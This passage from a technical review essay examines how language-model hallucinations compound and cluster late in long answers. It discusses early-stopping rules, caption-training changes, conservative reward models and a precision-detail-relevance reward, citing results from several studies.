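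Corruption also hurts 2 to 7 times as much as repair helps, depending on the measure. One likely reason is that the answers with the most to repair are those where the model was already performing poorly, and correct letters in the text so far don't make it better at the task.

Wrong letters matter even though the right answer never depends on them. My best guess is that the model uses earlier letters to keep track of its place, but the experiment did not test this.

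A model has to know which letter of the input comes next, and it could find its place by matching the letters it has just written against the input. Random letters would disrupt that match. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) offers some support from a different task, in which a model writes down a counter and reads it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the task hurt the counter far more than it hurt the simple processing done at each step. If models fail on DNA because they lose their place, the result may not carry over to tasks that don't require keeping track of a position in the input.

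Amit and colleagues caution that their edits spread random errors evenly through the text, while a model's own errors differ in kind and location and may have different effects.

### A limit on the harm from length

Longer answers also did worse when the share of correct letters stayed the same. Amit and colleagues estimated this effect statistically, without varying length experimentally. The chance of a correct next letter fell by 43 percentage points between the start of an answer and the longest lengths, with 95% of that fall occurring by about 67 letters. They conclude that length has a limited effect, while the correctness of the text so far determines how the rest of the answer goes.

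However, the effect of early errors can be large even if it is limited. According to the fitted curves, a model whose answer is entirely correct so far has a 92% chance of getting the next letter right near the start, but only about 23% at the longest lengths. Near the start, making all the earlier letters wrong causes almost as large a drop, from 92% to 25%. If each unit is a single letter, as the description of the task suggests, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the fall may level off only because accuracy has already reached the level of guessing.

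### Why the biographies gave a different answer

The two experiments differ in the number of errors, the kind of task and the method of scoring, and the first of these explains part of the contrast in their results. Falsifying the first sentence of a biography lowered that sentence's precision by 14 points, which is less than one extra false claim if the sentence contains five claims. By the end of a biography of about 65 claims, the added error makes up roughly 1% of the text. Even at the rate found for DNA, this would lower the precision of later claims by less than half a point, which is too little to notice.

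The second sentence allows a fairer comparison, because the model has written only the first sentence by then. On the DNA task, when the correctness of the whole answer so far falls by 14 points and the last ten letters are free to change too, accuracy on the next letter is about 6 points lower. GPT-4o's second sentences lost half a point. So recalling facts about a person seems less sensitive to earlier errors than converting a string of letters. This makes sense, since the person's name is in the prompt and most facts about a career don't depend on the exact birth date.

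The two results are compatible. The DNA experiment is good evidence that a model's errors can cause more errors, and exact matching makes the measured size of the effect trustworthy for that task. The biography experiment covers only one mild mistake, and the checker's own errors could hide a small effect. The natural next test would be to falsify a third of the claims in a biography, since neither experiment shows what would happen then.

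Tasks made of many small steps behave more like the DNA task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when they see their own past errors, an effect it calls "self-conditioning". Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance considerably, while asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Limiting what the model sees works only when a step doesn't depend on anything much earlier, which rules out most long documents.

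*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* summarizes this work as finding that self-conditioning occurred regardless of model size but disappeared when models reasoned before each answer. In SALT, reasoning models' errors also followed earlier errors. But that finding comes from unedited answers, where skips and hard problems can produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence against the benefit of reasoning.

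### Snowballing from a wrong first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" and tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities.

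ChatGPT and GPT-4 began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working on the problem. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. After a wrong answer, the models wrote a justification for it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked about such claims in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models made these errors because they stayed consistent with their first word, not because they lacked the knowledge.

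The recognition figures are less conclusive than they look because every justification was false. The right response to every check was "no", so a model that leaned toward "no" would have scored well without knowing much. The researchers also never changed the first word to see whether the justification changed with it, the kind of test SALT's edits provide.

The other experiment is more persuasive. When told to think step by step, the models made no errors on the senator questions, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. Committing to an answer too early was clearly a large part of the problem, although working through the steps also gives a model more computation to find the answer.

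Snowballing of this kind requires a claim that the rest of the text must support, such as a wrong "no". A wrong birth date needs no supporting argument, which may be another reason why the false openings did so little harm.

### Whether errors gather near the end

Errors can be more common late in a text even if none of them causes another, for example because the model has already stated its most reliable facts. Several studies have looked at where errors occur in ordinary writing, and their results conflict.

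Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, asked five models for bullet-point summaries of the information on a given topic in sets of two to ten documents. They compared each point with a reference list of relevant information. Later points in a summary were less likely to match, except among the first three, where the trend was reversed because models often opened with a general remark that matched nothing.

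In the worst case, 75% of a model's content counted as hallucinated, but this included points that were off-topic or too general to be informative, as well as false ones. When Belem and colleagues read more than 700 points themselves, fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors on news articles. Most errors were redundant, irrelevant or uninformative points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaways", so the decline toward the end is probably due more to padding than to fabrication.

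Belem and colleagues asked the same models for summaries on topics that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway up to 44% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 79%.

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) also finds that unsupported content tends to appear in the final part of summaries of long documents. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports a similar rise in image captions, where 7% of first claims about objects included an invented object, compared with 20% of claims from the fourth onward.

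By contrast, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, found no systematic rise in hallucination toward the end of answers. They cite earlier work that did find one, including research on "semantic drift", in which a model writes correct facts first and incorrect ones later. Their data were Llama-3.1-8B's answers about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. They grouped the answers by length and compared claims at the same relative position, so that late positions didn't come only from long answers.

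This was a side analysis in a paper about detecting false claims, and two features of the data could hide a rise in errors. The results cover answers of up to about 12 claims, with too few of the longer answers for firm conclusions. GPT-4o's biographies contained about 60 claims, and their precision still fell by only a few points. Vazhentsev and colleagues also removed about a fifth of the claims because they were vague or didn't name their subject. If models pad the ends of their answers, this filter would remove some of the padding.

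The evidence for a decline is fairly good for summaries and captions, but how steep the decline is depends on the task and on whether padding counts as an error. Early errors, a lack of material and the habit of ending with a general remark could all produce it, so we can't infer the cause from the decline alone.

### A rising count is not a rising rate

Errors per story and errors per 10,000 words can diverge, just as errors per answer and errors per claim do. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Lost in Stories*. They gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used a language model to find contradictions, such as a character whose appearance changes. Many models wrote far less than requested.

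| System | Average words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| SuperWriter | 6,036 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long, so its error rate was about a sixth of GPT-4o's. SuperWriter, a system that writes in several stages, had the same error rate as Grok 4 but made twice as many errors per story because its stories were about twice as long.

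Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly linearly with the length of the story. Doubling the length would double the errors if the error rate were constant, but quadruple them if the rate rose in proportion to length. Roughly linear growth is therefore evidence against a steep rise in the rate, although it can't rule out a small one. The correlation between length and errors was much stronger for some models than for others, at 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

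The straight line is a little surprising for contradictions, since each one involves two statements, and a story with twice as many statements has about four times as many pairs that could conflict. Most pairs are unrelated, but the result suggests that models don't become inconsistent as quickly as the number of possible conflicts grows. Fiction also has an advantage over biography here, because a model inventing a story can't run out of facts.

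The contradictions also weren't concentrated at the end. For six of the seven types of error whose positions Li and colleagues report, the average contradiction came between 34% and 49% of the way through the story. But their checker may have missed some later ones. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, it found 55%, while two professional writers found 17%. If it overlooks more errors as a story goes on, then errors rise faster with length than the straight line suggests, and the endings contain more contradictions than it found.

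## Cutting answers off and teaching models when to end them

If the least reliable claims tend to come late, the simplest remedy is to end the answer sooner. In 2024, researchers tried cutting biographies off partway, changing how image-describing models learn to stop, and changing what models learn from examples about unfamiliar subjects. Later work has helped distinguish methods that find the limit of a model's knowledge from those that only shorten its answers.

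### Finding where a biography turns false

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, measured semantic drift, the shift from correct facts to incorrect ones as a text goes on. They used the base version of Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, without the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They had it continue a text that began "This is a Wikipedia article about" and a person's name. Its biographies of 500 people averaged 44 claims each, and 45% of the claims were supported, according to an adapted version of FActScore.

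Their drift score looks for the best place to split a biography into a true part followed by a false part. For a split after the first k of N claims:

D(k) = ½ × [(supported claims among the first k) / k + (unsupported claims among the rest) / (N − k)]

The drift score is the highest value of D(k), and the drift point is the k that gives it. The Lovelace biography has five true claims followed by two false ones, so a split after the fifth claim gives the maximum score of 1. If the two false claims came first, the best split would score only 0.33.

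Llama 2's biographies had an average score of 0.78. Six other models scored between 0.77 and 0.79, although their precision ranged from 25% for Falcon-7B to 54% for GPT-4.

An average of 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds, because the score is calculated at the best split, chosen after the fact. If a biography of average accuracy starts with a true claim, splitting it right after that claim gives 100% on the left and about 57% on the right. That already scores 0.78, whatever the order of the remaining claims. A shuffling test provides better evidence. About 40% of the biographies scored 0.75 or more, and when Spataru and colleagues shuffled the claims in each of these 1,000 times, under 2% of the shuffled versions scored as high on average. So roughly 40% of the biographies turned from true to false more sharply than chance would explain.

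The drift point usually came early. In 37% of the biographies, it fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% had ten correct claims before the first error. In one example, a single correct fact about a rugby player is followed by an invented career at clubs in England and Australia. Another correctly describes Queen Suthida of Thailand as a former flight attendant, then falsely as a former actress, model, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. Accuracy declined much more steeply than in GPT-4o's biographies, which lost only a few points of precision over 500 words.

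### Where to cut

The ideal stop in this study cuts each biography at its drift point. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing which claims are true, but it is a target for the practical rules.

One practical rule ends the biography as soon as the end-of-sequence token is among the five (or ten) most likely next tokens. Another has the model write three more biographies of the same person, then scores each sentence of the original for inconsistency by comparing it with the most similar sentence in each of the others. Facts the model has learned well should recur, while invented ones should vary. The rule ends the biography before the first sentence whose score is 30%, 50% or 70% higher than that of the opening sentence.

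The last column below shows the number of true claims minus the number of false claims, calculated from the average length and precision.

| Rule | Claims | Precision | True claims kept | False claims removed | True minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% | 0% | −4.8 |
| Ideal stop | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% | 92.5% | +6.3 |
| End token in top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% | 75.1% | +2.3 |
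| End token in top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% | 93.6% | +2.2 |
| Inconsistency up 70% | 17.7 | 64.8% | 58.4% | 74.4% | +5.2 |
| Inconsistency up 50% | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% | 82.2% | +4.7 |
| Inconsistency up 30% | 9.7 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 88.2% | +3.9 |

Every rule does better than leaving the biographies uncut, because most of the text it removes is false. But even stopping at the ideal point removes 58% of the true claims. About a third of the claims after the drift point are true, and a rule that only chooses where to stop removes them along with the false ones. If the penalty for a false claim is less than about half the credit for a true one, the uncut biographies are better than the ideally cut ones.

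At a similar length of 13 or 14 claims, the consistency rule is almost ten points more accurate than the end-token rule, but it needs about ten times as much computation. Spataru and colleagues also tried measures of how unsure the model was about its next token, but these correlated little with accuracy.

The best practical result came from improving the sentences as well as cutting them. The model wrote five versions of each sentence, and a program kept the most consistent one. Together with the 70% rule, this gave 22.8 claims per biography at 63.7% precision, or 6.2 more true claims than false ones. That margin nearly matches the ideal stop's, with 14.5 true claims instead of 8.2.

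Early stopping worked less well outside biographies. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, the end-token rule cut the average text from 223 tokens to 60. Two of four measures of agreement with the real article improved, but the other two fell by more than a third.

### A stopping rule that ignored the content

If errors are more common late in a text, cutting every biography after 13 claims would raise precision too. *Know When To Stop* doesn't include a fixed cut like this in its comparison of rules, so we can't tell from it how much the consistency rule gains from choosing a different stopping point for each person.

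Suppose a model writes biographies of a famous actor and a local judge. Its first 30 claims about the actor and its first four about the judge are true, and all later claims are false. Cutting both biographies after 17 claims keeps 21 true claims and 13 false ones. Stopping after 30 claims for the actor and four for the judge keeps 34 true claims and no false ones. Both rules produce 34 claims in total, and both produce fewer false claims than writing 30 about each person. The second rule does better because it stops each biography at the limit of the model's knowledge rather than at a fixed length.

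In *Beyond Truncation* (November 2026), Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues compare any method that shortens answers with simply cutting the model's own answer to the same length. To pass, the method has to preserve more of the content than the cut does. They built a stopping rule that seemed to respond to the model's uncertainty, then proved that it could not pass this test.

Before a model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities, their rule raises the score of the end token. Call the gap between the top-scoring token and the end token m. The rule adds g × ℓ × 1.1 × m to the end token's score. Here ℓ rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer. The other factor, g, rises from 0 to 1 with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The answer ends when the addition is larger than the gap:

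g × ℓ × 1.1 × m > m, which simplifies to g × ℓ × 1.1 > 1

The gap m cancels out, so the rule depends only on length and entropy, not on how close the model was to stopping. It ends an answer at the first moderately uncertain token after a set position, which falls between token 377 and token 396 depending on the model. Entropy can be high because the model lacks knowledge, but it is also high wherever a sentence could continue in several equally good ways.

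On test questions, the rule removed 20% to 34% of the text from three models' answers, and the results stayed within the limits the researchers had set in advance for similarity to the full answers. But when they examined 17 answers from Mistral-7B step by step, they found that the rule had shortened eight of them, all between tokens 385 and 400, and that seven of the eight cuts were mid-sentence. The rule had removed 56 sentences with new content and none of the 12 redundant ones.

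Alyosify and colleagues measured how much content remained, but did not check whether it was true. Cutting a biography at token 390 might still remove more errors than facts, but the cut would come at the same point whether the subject was the actor or the judge.

The researchers also tested 23 families of methods that need no training, and none selected content better than a plain cut unless it had outside information about which content mattered. Their one success, a program that hides a sentence when the text already shown implies it, beat the plain cut on every automatic measure. But when the researchers read 936 of its omissions, they judged 59% harmful. For example, the program hid "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" because the sentence seemed to restate the question. Automatic scores can evidently miss the loss of the answer itself. In a revised version, about one omission in ten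 was harmful.

A variant of the consistency rule stops the answer whenever inconsistency passes a fixed level, even in the opening sentence. It therefore acts more like a check on whether the model knows enough about the subject to answer. At one setting, Spataru and colleagues found that it produced no biography for 272 of the 500 people, while precision for the rest reached 88.7%. Opening sentences were least consistent for little-known people, so the missing biographies were mostly theirs.

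### Captions with more detail than the model can see

For a model that describes images, the limit is what it can make out in the picture. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that such models already tend to stop there, but that their training weakens this tendency. A language model writes the training captions for LLaVA, a widely used open model, by combining several human annotations or the output of specialized vision systems into a long paragraph. These captions can mention objects too small or unclear for LLaVA to recognize, so to match them it has to learn to write about things it can't see.

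To find out what makes LLaVA-1.5 stop writing, Yue and colleagues gave it captions of fixed length and measured the probability of the end token after each sentence. The probability rose when they covered the image with noise, and fell when they added a second image beside the first or hid the first 30 tokens of the caption from the model. Length alone can't explain these changes, because the position in the text stayed the same. The model appears to compare what the caption has covered with what the image shows.

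Their remedy changes the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the word "In", 0.3 to the end token and 0.2 to everything else. The training caption continues, "In the background". The change works as follows:

1. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. To reduce it, training raises the score of "In" and lowers the score of every other token, including the end token. The model learns not to stop here, even if it can see nothing more to describe.
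2. The new loss leaves the end token out of the calculation wherever the caption continues. The probability of "In" becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. Training no longer lowers the end token's score.
3. Where the caption really does end, the ordinary loss still applies, and it raises the end token's score.

Training with this loss can raise the probability of the end token but never directly lower it, so we should expect shorter captions whether or not the model has learned anything about how well it perceives images. The results below are for 500 images with labeled objects, before and after one pass of training with this loss on about 23,000 detailed captions. Recall is the share of the labeled objects that the captions mention.

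| Model | Caption length | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 101 → 80 | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 101 → 85 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| LLaVA 7B | 58 → 40 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87 → 62 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

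The benefit varies a lot between models. MiniGPT-v2's answers became more than a quarter shorter with no loss of recall. The older LLaVA lost almost eight points of recall, while its share of invented objects barely changed. Simply cutting its answers short might have achieved about the same result.

Yue and colleagues compared their method with cruder ways to shorten LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions. Keeping only the first part of each caption, or adding a bonus for stopping, either removed fewer hallucinations or lowered recall more than their method did. Further training with the ordinary loss had no lasting effect, so their method's improvement didn't come just from extra training.

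The retrained LLaVA-1.5 7B omitted 337 objects that the original had mentioned, and 244 of them (72%) were not in the image. Retraining did more than make the captions end earlier. Invented objects fell from 0.90 to 0.63 per caption and real ones from 2.45 to 2.40. If those averages cover the same 500 images, the net loss was only about 135 invented and 25 real objects, so the new captions must also have added around 110 invented and 70 real objects.

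### Removing the captions that discourage stopping

The second remedy in *Less is More* keeps the ordinary loss and removes the worst captions from the training data. An already trained LLaVA-1.5 reads each caption and gives the end token some probability p at every position. Two sums then measure the caption's likely effect:

- The harm is the sum of −ln(1 − p) over every position where the caption continues. It is 0.11 for a position where p = 0.1 and 2.3 where p = 0.9, so it is largest for captions that run on past points where the model would have stopped.
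- The benefit is −ln(p) at the position where the caption ends. It is large when the model did not expect the ending and so has something to learn from it.

Yue and colleagues subtracted the benefit from the harm, removed the captions with the highest results, and trained the older LLaVA on the rest.

| Training data removed | Caption length | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects | Recall |
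|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| 20% most harmful | 46 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| 20% at random | 69 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| 20% least harmful | 101 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing the least harmful fifth of captions hardly changed the average length of the training data, yet the model's captions became 74% longer. A model therefore learns when to stop from more than the average length of its examples. Each row comes from a single training run, and removing data at random moved the last two columns by two or three points, so small differences mean little. The contrast between removing the most and the least harmful captions is too large to dismiss as noise. However, the filter's gain came with a six-point loss of recall, and removing only the worst 10% had no benefit.

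### Stopping when the image loses its influence

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, look for the same limit while the model is writing, without retraining it. They calculate how strongly the model's next-token scores would respond to small changes in the image, the question and the text so far. When the image accounts for too little of the total influence, the caption stops. (The paper's formula applies this check just after an "end-of-sequence" token, but the text would already be over at that point, so the check presumably comes at the end of a sentence.)

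The researchers set the threshold by hand for each model, at 2.5% for mPLUG-Owl2, 7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 25% for InstructBLIP. This tenfold range suggests that the threshold doesn't measure visual support on the same scale in each model.

The stopping rule is one part of a larger method that also strengthens the image's influence on each word. Adding the rule to the other parts shortened the three models' captions by 11% to 13%. The share of captions with an invented object fell by 5 to 7 points, and recall fell by 2 to 3 points. The share of invented objects among all objects fell by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. The per-caption rate, like any per-answer error rate, tends to fall when the text gets shorter. In their breakdown of the method, Wang and colleagues don't compare the rule with a fixed cut of the same length, so it's unclear whether the rule works better than plain shortening. The other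 parts reduced invention on all three models and slightly raised recall, so they appear to offer a better tradeoff.

### What unfamiliar examples teach

Developers also train text models on examples that contain information the models haven't learned. They usually adapt a model to a task by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of example questions and answers. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the unfamiliar examples in this set determine what a model does when it hasn't learned the answer to a question.

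If the model has already learned a fact, it can learn to connect the question to the right answer. If it hasn't, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions generally look like. The result is a kind of blind guess, the same for every unfamiliar question, which the model then gives to new questions it can't answer.

Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. They called a question unfamiliar if the original model got it wrong in more than six of 12 attempts, and they prepared three versions of the training data:

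- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar test questions and still answered most familiar ones correctly.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it said "I don't know" about equally often however familiar the question was.

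I think the contrast between the last two versions is the most useful result in the paper. Both were trained on the same number of abstention examples, but only one learned when to abstain, because its examples matched the gaps in its own knowledge.

The same idea should apply to detail in longer answers. In the published version of the paper, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian on record to die in a collision with a car in Great Britain. In their example, a model trained on a detailed account of her life, with facts it can't have learned before, later describes Edith Wilson, the wife of Woodrow Wilson, as a former seamstress and the wife of Lyndon Johnson. A model trained instead on the bare statement that Driscoll died in a motor accident writes only that Wilson was a former first lady. The example illustrates the hypothesis, but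 the paper reports no experiment that compares detailed and pared-down training answers. Pared-down answers are hard to collect because each one has to leave out facts the model hasn't learned and keep those it has.

### A reward model that distrusts what it doesn't know

For longer answers, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers to imitate. Their reward is 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so a claim is worth including if it is more than 60% likely to be true. FActScore was too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so they used it to label 10,000 answers for each task and trained a reward model on those labels to predict the score.

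The reward model was also a version of Llama 2 7B, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and it too had to guess about unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues reasoned that guessing too high does more damage than guessing too low, because it rewards the invention of plausible detail. The direction of the guess depends on the examples:

- A standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5. Many of these contained true claims that Llama 2 didn't know, so the reward model learned that unfamiliar claims are often true.
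- A "conservative" reward model learned from Llama 2's own answers. When Llama 2 writes about something it doesn't know, it is usually wrong, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims a low score.

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward and the conservative one did not. The table shows the average share of true claims after training.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning only | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
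|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Book and film plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward also stated at least as many true facts as the one with supervised fine-tuning only, so its higher precision did not come only from saying less. Its answers were vaguer on subjects it had learned less about. For the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model set the story in a fictional town called Eastport and named the sisters and the actresses, while the conservative version wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The conservative version correctly mentioned puppets but wrongly described the work as short films.

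These "long-form" answers are short. The starting model learned from the first sentence of each Wikipedia entry, and the printed samples are one sentence long. So the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to give less detail about unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't show when a model would end a longer answer, such as a 500-word biography. The two reward models also differ in their training text as well as their caution. Only the conservative one learned from text much like the text it later scored, which may explain part of its advantage.

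### Learning to stop from examples that end in the right place

Supervised training can teach a model where to stop without any reward, if all its examples end where they should. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) found this in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* with the small models that complete code in programming editors. These models fill a gap in the code based on what comes before and after it. They often use functions or variables that don't exist, and often continue past the end of the gap.

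The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 real completions, each ending exactly where its gap ended. To distinguish wrong content from a failure to stop in the right place, they scored every output twice, first as written and then cut to the number of lines in the correct completion. The figures are the percentages of exact matches on Delulu, a test of 1,950 gaps likely to prompt this kind of invention.

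| Model | As written | Cut to the correct number of lines |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 45.7% | 52.0% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 58.5% | 59.2% |
| 7B, original | 42.8% | 48.8% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 61.4% | 61.8% |

Cutting answers to the right length raises the original models' scores by about six points and the fine-tuned models' scores by less than one, so the fine-tuned models have learned to stop on their own. For the 7B model, cutting alone would have produced about a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. On another test, which asks for whole blocks of code, cutting alone would have produced all of the improvement. The original 7B model scored 12.4% with its answers uncut and 30.1% with them cut to the right length, while the fine-tuned model scored 26.3%.

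Training on preferences did not reliably teach models when to stop. Erfanian and colleagues paired each correct completion with a plausible wrong one and used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a model to favor the better text in a pair. The 7B model then matched only 24.2% of the Delulu completions, far fewer than before training, and on other tests it kept writing past the gap. ORPO, a related method that also trains the model to imitate the correct completion, did about as well as supervised fine-tuning. This is probably because imitation gives the model the exact ending every time, while a preference between two texts provides little information about where either should end.

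Training also made the smaller model worse at longer completions. Most of the training completions were about one line long, and on a test that calls for several lines, the 3B model's exact matches fell from 27.1% to 11.0%. Erfanian and colleagues explain that it had learned to be brief everywhere, which means it had picked up a typical length as well as, or instead of, learning to stop where the gap ends. The 7B version of Qwen improved on the same test, from 16.1% to 22.9%, but StarCoder2-7B fell from 24.6% to 18.6%, so a larger model doesn't always avoid the problem.

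Stopping is easier to teach for code completion than for biographies, because the code after the gap shows where the new text has to end, and that point is the same for every model. In a biography, the right place to stop depends on the model. One that has learned thirty facts about a judge should write more than one that has learned four, and the end of the judge's Wikipedia article doesn't show where either should stop. Examples that teach this kind of stopping therefore have to match what a particular model has learned, as the "I don't know" answers did in the trivia experiment.

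## Reinforcement learning that rewards precision, detail and relevance

A model can also learn where to stop from scores on its own answers. Kang and colleagues did this with answers about one sentence long. Chen and colleagues at Meta tried it with answers containing dozens of claims, starting from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The hard part was choosing a score that the model couldn't raise just by saying very little, as it can with precision alone.

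### Preference pairs of equal length

The researchers first tried DPO, which trains a model to favor the better of two texts. They had a larger model write 7,000 factual questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Llama wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, after being shown two handwritten examples with reasoning followed by an answer that leaves out uncertain details. In the example about the Haymarket riot of 1886, the reasoning includes both two and six as possible death counts for a protest the day before, so the answer says only that police killed "several people". The researchers then trained Llama to imitate its most precise answer to each question. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

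The pairs came from the other 4,000 questions. From ten answers to each question, Chen and colleagues took the two with the largest gap in precision, as long as the gap was over 10 points and the lengths were within about 10%. They matched the lengths because removing false statements shortens an answer. Without matching, the more precise answer would tend to be the shorter one, and training would teach brevity along with accuracy. *FLAME* (2024), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, had found that DPO for factuality made answers to factual prompts slightly shorter.

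With matched lengths, DPO raised precision to 67.8%, and the answers had 25.7 supported claims, more than the original Llama's. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers for quality, it preferred the new ones only 37.8% of the time. The new answers were no shorter, but they were worse in some way that precision and the number of true claims don't measure.

### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues then turned to reinforcement learning, with this reward:

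R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore marks as supported. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

- The precision term, F/(T + 1), is ordinary precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims.
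- The detail term, λ·log(1 + F), grows with the number of supported claims, but more and more slowly. Going from 20 to 40 adds about as much as going from 10 to 20.
- For the relevance term, μ·W, the original Llama writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better. Its instructions say that it doesn't need to focus on factual accuracy.

During training, the model writes four answers to each question, and each answer's score counts relative to the four answers' average score. Suppose the four answers about Ada Lovelace are the invented biography given earlier and three shortened versions of it. The precision term is then as follows.

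| Answer | Supported / total claims | Precision | F/(T + 1) | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 1 / 1 | 100% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| First two sentences | 4 / 4 | 100% | 0.80 | +0.11 |
| First three sentences | 5 / 5 | 100% | 0.83 | +0.14 |
| All four sentences | 5 / 7 | 71% | 0.63 | −0.06 |

Ordinary precision gives the first three answers the same score. When 1 is added to the denominator, the one-sentence answer scores lowest, below even the answer with two invented claims.

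Scoring every answer this way would be too slow with the original VeriScore, which takes about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

### When another claim raises the reward

Chen and colleagues don't work out what the precision term favors, but the algebra is short. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported changes the expected value of the term from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). The new value is higher exactly when

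p > F/(T + 1)

A new claim therefore raises the term on average only if its probability of being supported is higher than the term's current value. That value is 0 for an empty answer, 0.5 after one supported claim and 0.83 after five. For the seven claims with probabilities from 0.98 down to 0.25, the term peaks at 0.73 after four claims, and a fifth claim with a probability of 0.60 would lower it. Ordinary precision would be highest after one claim.

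The threshold also rises as the model improves. It is about 50% for the original Llama's average answer, which has 23.5 supported claims out of 45.6, and 73% for an answer with 30 out of 40. Kang and colleagues' reward keeps the threshold at 60% however good the answer already is.

This condition doesn't depend on what the claim is about. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.50, but adding 20 correct claims about a related subject raises its score to 21/22, or 0.95. Even ordinary precision rewards such padding once an answer contains an error, because adding safe claims lowers the proportion that are false.

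### Results on six sets of prompts

The main model reached an average precision of 68.1%, up from 45.0%. GPT-4o chose the main model's answers over the original Llama's 54.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The six sets of prompts are LongFact, the biographies of 183 people from FActScore, and four others that call for factual answers. Each arrow runs from the original Llama to the trained model.

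| Prompts | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

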